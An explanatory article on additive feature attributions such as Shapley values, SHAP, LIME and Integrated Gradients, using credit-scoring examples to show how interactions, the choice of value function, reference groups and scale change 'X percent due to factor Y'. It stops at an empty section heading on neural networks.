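# Additive explanations and interacting models: what "X percent due to factor Y" leaves out

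## What is an additive explanation, and where do its numbers come from?

An additive explanation breaks one output of a model into a starting value and one number per feature, which together add up to the output. A feature is a single input, such as the number of late payments in a credit file or a word in a text. People often restate the features' numbers as percentages, so that a refusal becomes "48 percent due to late payments". Lenders used this form in credit scoring long before machine learning. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes credit scoring as a statistical way of measuring the risk that a current or prospective borrower poses.

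In a simple example, a lender's scorecard starts every applicant at 600 points and subtracts 60 for late payments, 40 for high card use and 25 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 475. Of the 125 points lost, late payments account for 48 percent, card use for 32 percent and the short history for 20 percent. These shares are true by construction because the scorecard subtracts 60 points for late payments whatever else is in the file, so an applicant who gets them removed from the record gains exactly 60 points.

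Even here the percentages depend on whom the refused applicant is compared with. The score of 600 belongs to somebody with none of the three problems. If the lender instead uses the average applicant, who loses 20, 30 and 15 points on the same lines and scores 535, the refused applicant is 60 points short. Late payments account for 40 of those points, so their share rises to 67 percent even though the scorecard is the same.

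### When the effects do not add up

In many models, the effect of a late payment depends on other factors. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research center drew up with a group of banks, gives a typical case: a recent late payment on an account that the borrower rarely uses may signal much less risk than one on an account in frequent use. As an invented example, suppose late payments lower the score by 20 points when card use is low and by 60 when it is high, while the rest of the scorecard stays the same.

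| Problems in the file | Scorecard | Interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 |
| Late payments only | 540 | 580 |
| High card use only | 560 | 560 |
| Late payments and high card use | 500 | 500 |
| Late payments, high card use and short history | 475 | 475 |

Both models give the applicant 475, but in the interacting model late payments alone lower the score by 20 points, high card use alone lowers it by 40, and the two together lower it by 100. The extra 40 points are the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) compute it by taking the output with both features known, subtracting the two outputs with only one known, and adding the output with neither known. Here that is 500 − 580 − 560 + 600, or −40. When the interaction is listed separately, each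 feature is left with its main effect, which is 20 points for late payments and 40 for card use.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the risk of default is 2 percent for borrowers with neither problem, 4 percent with late payments, 6 percent with high card use, and 12 percent with both. The separate increases add up to 6 percentage points and the combined increase is 10, so the interaction is 4 points. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, because late payments double the risk, high card use triples it, and both together multiply it by six.

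Both 20 and 60 are defensible answers to how many points the applicant lost because of late payments, but many people want a single number. When US lenders refuse credit or worsen its terms, they must give their principal reasons in an adverse action notice. They usually do so with reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "credit utilization too high". Bank managers and regulators want to see which inputs drive a model, customers want to find errors in their files, and a court may need to establish whether a forbidden characteristic affected a decision. This demand raises the questions of whether the lists of reasons misdescribe the computation behind the decision, and whether the duty to produce them changes which models institutions use, since a lender who must provide a list has some reason to prefer an additive model.

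### Models that people can read, and models that need a second step

An additive model can be nonlinear. A generalized additive model (GAM), for example, sums one curve per feature. FinRegLab mentions default risk that climbs slowly with the ratio of debt to income and then steeply past a threshold, and risk that is lower at average card utilization than at either extreme. A GAM can fit both patterns because each involves only one feature, but it cannot represent a late payment whose effect depends on card use. Some GAMs therefore add a limited number of pairwise terms. With one such term, the interacting model above can be written in a few lines: the score starts at 600 and loses 20 for late payments, 40 for high card use, 25 for a short history, and another 40 if late payments and high card use occur together.

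The machine learning models now common in lending are rarely simple sums over features. XGBoost, a popular method, can add up the outputs of thousands of decision trees, but a single tree may split applicants by card use and then by late payments, so a sum over trees is not a sum over features. Neural networks pass weighted mixtures of the inputs through one or more intermediate layers. A lender can avoid this problem by restricting the model in advance so that people can read its workings directly, which makes it an inherently interpretable model. Or the lender can build the model first and then compute a post-hoc explanation, which does not change the model. Most lenders combine the two approaches, according to FinRegLab, which also cautions that models sold as inherently interpretable can still involve complex mathematics.

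Whether a restriction reduces accuracy is an empirical question. In credit, the usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure works for any yes-or-no outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on four features to predict death within five years and obtained an AUC of 0.772. Given one person who died and one who survived, the model ranks the person who died as higher risk about 77 times in 100.

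### The Shapley value

A post-hoc list needs a rule for dividing up the output. The most common one comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. In the interacting model, late payments lower the output by 20 points if they are revealed before high card use and by 60 if they are revealed after it. High card use lowers it by 40 points before late payments and by 80 after them. The short history lowers it by 25 points in any position.

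A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Three features have six orders, and late payments come before card use in half of them, so the averages are 40 points for late payments, 60 for card use and 25 for the short history. The total is again 125. As percentages, the shares are 32, 48 and 20, whereas the scorecard gave 48, 32 and 20 for the same applicant with the same score. The change in the leading reason is defensible, since late payments alone lower the score far less in the interacting model. Still, no applicant loses 40 points for late payments under that model, because the loss is always either 20 or 60.

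In general, write n for the number of features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The last factor is the change that i brings when it joins S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two, and for late payments the sum is 20/3 + 20/6 + 60/6 + 60/3 = 40.

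Averaging a factor's contribution over orders can hide a change in its sign. Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the passengers of the *Titanic* and examined its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class. The model gave him a 96 percent chance of survival. When they revealed his sex, then his class, then his age, second class lowered his chance by 6.6 percentage points and his age raised it by 81.2. When they revealed age before class, age added 26.6 points and second class added 48. The list of Shapley values showed a gain of 24 points for class and did not show that class had lowered his chance in one of the orders.

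The case for the rule rests on axioms, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets out for models. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the difference between the output and the starting value. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features with interchangeable roles, and the dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a feature that never makes a difference. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

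Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a game that awards one point only if every member of some group is present, the dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and efficiency give each member an equal fraction of the point. Every possible game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in all of them. The interacting model is a sum of this kind, with four deductions, and the 40 points that require both late payments and high card use are split equally between the two solely because of symmetry.

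### What counts as unknown, and compared with whom

The theorem does not specify the value function v, the rule for calculating a model's output when some features are unknown. A credit model normally needs all its inputs, so somebody has to choose this rule, and the Shapley values are unique only for a given choice. The simplest choice fills in the unknown features with the values of one reference case. The interventional choice takes the unknown values from many cases, regardless of the known features, and averages the outputs. The conditional choice averages only over cases that share the known values. The interventional and conditional choices give the same result when the features are independent of each other, but features in credit files rarely are.

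*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a toy example to show how much the choice of value function can change the attributions. A moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, and does not use lifting ability. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional value function gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, while the interventional one gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. An auditor who saw only the conditional attributions would conclude that the model weighs both features equally. The dummy axiom still holds because it applies to v, and as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, a conditional v reflects the population's correlations as well as the model.

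A drawback of the interventional choice is that it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur in a real person. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. They used data from Lending Club, an online lender, to train a model that predicts loan defaults, then ranked each applicant's features by their shares and reset them to the average one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The first result is the relevant one for explaining a lender's decision, but it was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional share is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and resetting the feature to the average removes exactly that amount.

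The shares also depend on the reference group, the cases with which the explained case is compared. Merrick and Taly also used Lending Club data to explain why a model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a share of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share in both comparisons.

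An average over a group can also mislead when a factor's contribution is positive in some comparisons and negative in others. In a model of bicycle rentals that Merrick and Taly examined, the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210, because its positive and negative contributions largely cancelled. Yet it was the largest factor in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with single reference cases.

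### SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of three methods that produce many of the additive lists in use. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it and showed that six earlier methods share the additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions closely related to the classical axioms. The paper defines SHAP with the conditional value function, but its practical estimates often assume independent features, which amounts to using the interventional one. Estimates are usually necessary because an exact calculation needs the value of every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets. Tree ensembles are an exception, since a specialized version of SHAP uses their structure to compute exact values quickly.

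LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an older method, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It generates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the nearest copies the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME showed that one text classifier, which sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear formula to find. Lundberg and Lee later found a weighting of the copies that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values. LIME's own weighting does not, and its coefficients need not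 sum to the model's output.

Integrated Gradients suits models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, neural networks above all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input x′, for example an entirely black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. Along the way they add up how strongly the output f responds to each feature:

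IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The results sum to f(x) − f(x′). Economists know the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods.

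Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on a simple model with the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case being explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input because it stays the smaller one as the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley value assigns half the rise to each input. Both lists add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

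## When does "X percent due to factor Y" have an answer?

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 5 percent default risk for a reference applicant, who has no late payments and uses credit cards lightly. The risk is 8 percent with a late payment, 6 percent with heavy card use, and 20 percent with both. An applicant with both therefore has a risk 15 percentage points above the reference. The separate effects are 3 points and 1 point, which leaves 11 points for the interaction. At least three pairs of percentages correctly describe this applicant's extra risk.

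| What the figures measure | Late payment | Heavy card use | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in risk when the reference applicant acquires this problem alone | 3 points (20%) | 1 point (7%) | 27% |
| Fall in risk when the applicant with both loses this problem alone | 14 points (93%) | 12 points (80%) | 173% |
| Average of the two figures above, which is the Shapley value | 8.5 points (57%) | 6.5 points (43%) | 100% |

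If the model were additive, the applicant with both problems would have a risk of 9 percent, and every row would attribute 75 percent to the late payment and 25 percent to card use. In an additive model, "X percent due to factor Y" has a single answer once the reference applicant and the scale are fixed. If the factors interact, someone must also specify which question the percentage is meant to answer. The Shapley value is the exact answer to one such question, namely how much each factor adds on average when the factors are introduced in random order, but readers may want to know something else.

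### Causes that work together

The objection is older than machine learning, and its best-known statement is *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the practice of dividing human traits between genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thinks it just as absurd to split a man's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

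Scientists usually avoid this problem by changing the question. They use analysis of variance to divide the variation in height across a population, rather than one person's height, into parts associated with genes, environment, and their interaction. Lewontin objected that these parts depend on who is in the population as well as on how the causes work.

The main factor in the lender's model can change with the applicants, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 10 percent of a lender's applicants have a late payment, 10 percent have heavy card use, and the two problems are independent. Late payments then account for 52 percent of the variance in predicted risk, card use for 14 percent and the interaction for 34 percent. A second lender uses the same model for customers with damaged credit, of whom 80 percent have a late payment and half have heavy card use. For these customers, card use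 accounts for 59 percent of the variance, late payments for 29 percent and the interaction for 12 percent.

These percentages also can't be used to predict what happens when one source of variation disappears. If all of the first lender's applicants used their cards heavily, card use would explain none of the differences in their risk. Yet the variance in risk would grow to six times its former size, because a late payment would now make a 14-point difference for every applicant. Lewontin describes the same effect in genetics, where holding the environment constant can increase the variation in a trait.

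Lewontin would rather study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Geneticists cannot test human lives under every combination, but a lender can run its model on any inputs, and the four risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent make up a complete table of this kind. This weakens the analogy between models and organisms. The lender knows how the factors combine and only has trouble stating it briefly, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the length of the table.

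Some joint effects can be divided between their causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010), an essay from 1988, begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one. The two forces add up, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. Genes and environment have no separate laws of this kind, since an organism with genes and no environment does not grow. An additive scorecard falls between the two cases. Nobody can say how much of a score of 475 is due to late payments, but the shortfall from the reference score of 600 can be divided exactly among the factors.

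Defenders of the analysis of variance have replied that the question can have an answer even if that answer holds only for the population and environments studied. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, contrasts Lewontin's view with that of the philosopher Neven Sesardic, who defends heritability (the genetic share of the variance) as evidence about causes. Oftedal suggests that the two use different concepts of genetic causation and have different purposes. A plant breeder who will sow the same varieties in the same fields next year can use a share that holds only for those varieties and fields, but a doctor looking for a treatment cannot, because a trait whose variation is entirely genetic today may still respond to a new diet.

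The critics respond by asking which population should count. *Diversity and its causes*, a later restatement of Lewontin's argument, lists three candidates: an even spread of genotypes and environments, a distribution that suits the researcher's interests, and the one history has produced. Anyone who explains a credit decision faces the same choice when picking the reference group.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100 percent

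Epidemiologists met this problem with the attributable fraction, which they use to set priorities for prevention. The attributable fraction of an exposure is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not occur without it. The same measure can be applied to 100 borrowers with both late payments and heavy card use, of whom 20 default. Only 6 would default without the late payments, so the attributable fraction for late payments is 70 percent. Without the heavy card use, 8 would default, so the fraction for card use is 60 percent. The two fractions add up to 130 percent, although removing both factors would prevent only 15 of the 20 defaults, or 75 percent.

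The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model explains the surplus. In this model, a case occurs when a full set of component causes comes together, and removing any one of them prevents the case. Suppose that 5 of the 20 defaults would happen anyway, 3 need only the late payment, 1 needs only the card use, and 11 need both. Each of those 11 defaults counts once for late payments and once for card use. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a study of smoking in Canada, gives the example of heart disease that results from smoking, inactivity and a poor diet together, and treats the overlap as an opportunity for prevention, since there is more than one way to prevent the same case.

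A surplus can also come from the arithmetic alone, without any interaction. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures, where no worker has both. One doubles the risk of cancer and affects 20 percent of workers, and the other triples it and affects 30 percent. The standard formula gives fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 percent, which sum to 54.2 percent, but the two exposures jointly account for about 44 percent. The sum is too high because each fraction's denominator omits the cases caused by the other exposure. When both denominators include all cases, the fractions are about 11 and 33 percent, which add up to the joint figure.

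When the overlap is real, one remedy is to give it its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights that sum to 100 percent across the different kinds of causal pie. For the 20 defaults, the weights would be 25 percent for causes outside the two problems, 15 percent for late payments alone, 5 percent for card use alone and 55 percent for the two together. Some Shapley interaction indices also list the interaction separately.

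The weights require assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the risks. Suppose one of the 100 borrowers would default with either problem alone. The same four risks then imply 5 defaults that would happen anyway, 2 that need only the late payment, none that need only the card use, 1 that either problem would cause, and 12 that need both. Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in 1988 that attributable fractions generally do not reveal in how many cases an exposure played a causal role. Here, the risks are enough to calculate that 14 defaults would disappear without late payments, but not to count the defaults in which late payments played some part.

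Another answer is to tie each fraction to an action. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006), the epidemiologist Beverly Levine argues that better statistics cannot repair the usual interpretations of the measure, and that researchers must specify an intervention and its consequences. The applicant with both problems can pay down the cards this month, which lowers the model's risk estimate by 12 points. The 14 points for late payments describe a change the applicant can only wait for.

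### The amount of interaction depends on the scale

Many credit models add up effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a risk of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose two factors each multiply the odds by 4. Their effects add exactly on the log-odds scale, so each accounts for half of the rise, and no rule for dividing an interaction is needed. On the probability scale, either factor alone raises the risk from 5 to 17.4 percent, and both together raise it to 45.7 percent. The combined rise of 40.7 points is 15.9 points more than the sum of the separate rises. Removing one factor when both are present lowers the risk by 28.3 points, or 70 percent of the combined rise.

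Both descriptions fit the same model. "Half due to each" is a fact about the model in log-odds, but in percentage points it is a convention for dividing the 15.9 points that neither factor produces alone.

A change of scale does not always remove an interaction. In the lender's model, switching to log-odds reduces the interaction from 73 percent of the rise to 55 percent, and changes the Shapley shares from 57 and 43 percent to 60 and 40 percent. If the effects of the two problems were additive in log-odds, the joint risk would be about 9.5 percent, far below the model's 20 percent.

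With two factors, the choice of scale cannot change which has the larger Shapley value, because the gap between the two values equals the gap between their separate effects. With three factors, it can. Suppose that among applicants with a long credit history, a late payment alone raises the risk to 10 percent and heavy card use alone raises it to 5 percent, while among applicants with a short history the figures are 50 and 56 percent. For an applicant with a short history, a late payment and heavy card use, card use has the larger Shapley value in percentage points and the late payment has the larger one in log-odds, whatever the remaining risks are. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give different leading reasons because one uses software that explains the probability and the other uses software that explains the log-odds.

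Researchers have not found a scale that is right for every purpose. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that joint effects on disease may be additive, multiplicative or something else, and that it is hard to infer from statistical models how causes combine inside a body. In lending, the purpose helps in choosing a scale. Expected losses rise in proportion to the probability of default, which favours percentage points. Someone checking how the model calculated its output needs the scale on which the model adds.

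### How much the shares leave out

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared four ways of summarizing a whole model as one curve per feature. No additive summary describes a non-additive model perfectly, and the four methods handled the interactions differently. One of them, distillation, trains an additive model to imitate the original. For the lender's table, with equal weight on all four combinations, the best additive imitation starts at 2.25 percent and adds 8.5 points for a late payment and 6.5 for card use. The two added amounts are the Shapley values again, but the imitation is off by 2.75 points on each of the four risks.

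Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, turn this kind of error into a warning light for each feature. They treat every set of known features as a corner of a cube, with an edge wherever one more feature becomes known. Two features give a square. Each edge that reveals late payments carries the resulting change in the output, which is 3 points on one edge and 14 on the other, and the remaining edges carry zero. The method then looks for a function on the corners, vᵢ, whose differences along the edges come as close as possible to these numbers:

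∇ᵢv = ∇vᵢ + rᵢ

Here ∇ᵢv is the list of edge numbers for feature i, ∇vᵢ is the closest list that comes from a function on the corners, and rᵢ, the difference between them, is the Shapley residual. The Shapley value is vᵢ at the corner where all features are known, minus vᵢ at the corner where none are. For late payments it is 8.5, as before, and the residual has a size of 2.75 on each of the four edges. The residual's length is 5.5, half the interaction. Dividing this length by the length of ∇ᵢv gives 0.38 for late payments and 0.46 for card use. Both ratios would be zero in an additive model.

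The residuals can distinguish models that have the same shares. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point where every input is 1, with independent inputs that average zero. All the Shapley values are 1 in both models, but raising x₂ by 1 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ are above zero only in the second model.

Their invented admissions rule is more troubling. It admits men to one department and women to the other, and rejects everyone else. For a woman rejected from the first department, gender and department both have a Shapley value of zero, even though a man applying to the same department would have been admitted. The values are zero because each feature's separate effect and its interaction cancel out.

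The cancellation also occurred in a model trained on real data, a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light level at ten in the morning, learning the light level raises the predicted chance of occupancy by 16 percentage points if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 24 if the hour is known. These two effects average close to zero, so a reader could easily conclude that light hardly matters.

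Shapley values can still be defended as averages, which are legitimate summaries, and the residual measures how much they conceal. But the residual does not show what the interaction is. Kumar and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that it helps people make better decisions, and exact calculation becomes impractical at 20 to 30 features. A large residual also does not prove that the model has interactions. With the conditional value function, even the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ has residuals that grow with the correlation between its inputs, because the function makes the explanation depend on the distribution of the data as well as on the model.

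### Questions that a list of shares cannot settle

An additive model could start at 5 percent and add 8.5 points for a late payment and 6.5 for card use. For an applicant with both problems, it would produce the same Shapley list as the interacting model. But paying down the cards lowers the risk by 6.5 points in the additive model and by 12 in the interacting one, and a reader who sees only the list can't tell which applies.

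Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general version. Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares meet two conditions. The shares must sum to the difference between the output and its average over the reference cases, and in a model that sums one function per feature, each feature's share must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Suppose someone uses the shares to test which of two hypotheses is true about how the output responds to one feature near the case at hand, for example that a higher income would raise the risk or that it would lower it. The test's guaranteed success rates under the two hypotheses can add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

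The proof is easy to see for a model with a single feature, where the share is the output for this case minus the average output over the reference cases. If the model is changed far from the case but not near it, the average changes while the local behaviour stays the same. If the model can be changed freely enough in this way, any local behaviour is compatible with any share.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models do not. Because the theorem concerns guarantees over the whole family, it leaves open whether the models people train behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for one very simple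 family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the share disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, with ten neural networks for each. They used the shares to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these guesses by moving the feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and watching the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

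Part of the failure on the first task comes from how the test used the shares. In a linear model, a feature that raises the output has a negative SHAP value for everyone who is below average on it. If values are spread evenly around the average, a test that uses only the share would do no better than chance even on a linear model, although anyone who also knew the feature's value could calculate the coefficient exactly. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with a baseline of minimum values, which no feature value falls below. The failure on the second task is harder to attribute to the test, which used only the size of the share, because in a linear model that size would have provided some information.

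So the defenders' reply has merit, but it means that a Shapley value shouldn't be read as a forecast of what a small change would do. The value compares a case with a reference group. Many readers want the forecast, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses shares as one. They recommend stating the question and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which the model is sensitive to a feature, with no false alarms.

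Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, measure the shares against a stricter idea of a reason, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

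This can happen even in a model with only two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. Suppose the output is 1 whenever A is yes. When A is no, the output is 0 if B is yes and 4 if B is no. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. When both inputs are yes, A alone guarantees the output, so B is irrelevant. Revealing A first lowers the expected output by 0.5, after which B changes nothing. Revealing B first lowers it by 1, after which A raises it by 0.5. The Shapley value of A is the average of its two contributions, which is zero, and B gets the whole difference of −0.5.

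The zero comes from outputs irrelevant to this case, namely the 0 and the 4 that the model gives when A is no. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), from the same line of research, criticizes the use of expected outputs as the value function for this reason. This diagnosis favors the defenders because it does not fault the division rule. If v(S) is instead 1 when the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, the same rule gives A all the credit and B none.

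How often trained models produce such reversals is an open question, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* names as a direction for research. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by the same researchers, reports little or no correlation in experiments between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. If this holds widely, users also have an estimation problem, which does not count against the rule itself.

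In the lender's model the two problems reinforce each other. Features can also duplicate each other, and Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the Shapley value then gives important features too little. They rewrite it as a feature's separate effect plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the others, so every negative interaction pulls the value down. Their first example is

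f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Feature 8 can supply 7 points by itself and feature 4 can supply only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. A similar thing happens when an output levels off near a maximum, as a probability does. In a second example, a feature with a weight of 7 gets a smaller value than one with a weight of 2, because another strong feature has already pushed its part of the output close to the ceiling.

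Chang and colleagues blame the efficiency axiom, which forces the shares to sum to the total. Their alternative drops the axiom and counts only positive interactions, which gives 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4. Whether the original ranking was wrong depends on the question. Removing feature 8 lowers the output by only 1, because three other features supply 6, while removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley ranking is therefore sensible for showing what the result depends on, but the new rule is better for finding features that could have produced the result alone. Chang and colleagues caution against removing negative interactions when a fall in the output is meaningful, as it often is when a model predicts a quantity.

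When two credit factors duplicate each other, their shares overstate how much removing one of them would lower the risk. Suppose a late card payment and a late loan payment are signs of the same trouble, so that either one raises the risk from 5 to 15 percent and both together raise it to 16. Each has a Shapley share of 50 percent, but removing one lowers the risk by only 1 point, or 9 percent of the 11-point rise. Reinforcement makes shares understate the effect, as in the earlier example, where the late payment's share was 57 percent but removing it would have undone 93 percent of the rise.

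### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

So far the model has been fixed, but a lender usually tries several and keeps one, and the choice affects the reasons as well as the decisions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds, on 24 public datasets. All five models' yes-or-no predictions matched on about 68 percent of the test cases. For those cases, the study compared SHAP's feature rankings for each pair of models using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

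In 77 percent of comparisons, the two models' lists differed in at least one of the top three features. For one dataset of American adults with income as the outcome, XGBoost's lists typically began with marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's began with education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have been alarmed by the logistic regression's explanations and reassured by XGBoost's, although both models gave these people the same answer.

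Giving the same answer is a weak condition, however, because one model may put an applicant just over the threshold and another far over it. If two models give the same number for every possible input, their Shapley values must be identical once the value function is fixed, because the calculation uses only the outputs. The logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, at 79 percent against about 82 for the tree ensembles. The study computed SHAP with one algorithm for the trees and another for the regression, so part of the gap may come from the explanations rather than the models.

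Thackshanaramana relies most on a controlled experiment in which copies of XGBoost with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 62 percent of cases. The perfect agreement is probably less informative than it looks, because the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so a new seed tends to reproduce the same model. Neural networks, whose training starts from random values, disagreed substantially with each other in 34 percent of comparisons. Thackshanaramana concedes that this complicates the claim that model type is what matters.

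The general finding has support beyond this study. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which examines the variety among equally good models, cautions that different attributions for the same decision are evidence that two models use different features, but not conclusive evidence that they work by different mechanisms.

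Attributions can easily differ when features are correlated. Suppose two entries in a credit file are equal for every real applicant, and two models make the same predictions for all of these applicants, but one model uses only the first entry and the other uses only the second. The interventional value function gives all the credit to the entry each model uses. The conditional value function splits the credit equally in both cases, so its attributions don't show which entry each model uses.

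Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can simultaneously reflect the particular model, stay the same after retraining, and order every feature without ties. A computer has checked the four-line proof. If two equally good models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that is the same for both must either contradict one model or leave the pair unordered. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed unstable rankings after retraining. In the paper's credit example, the leading factor could switch between income and the debt-to-income ratio depending on the random seed. The theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole model, though, and does not by itself show how often one applicant's reasons would change.

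They say this is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes Shapley values correctly for each model. To reduce reversals, they average the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the order is unstable, which brought reversals below 1 percent. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about default. But a lender that used one model to refuse an applicant has to give reasons based on that model, and the averaged scores may not reflect them.

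## How do neural networks combine their inputs?

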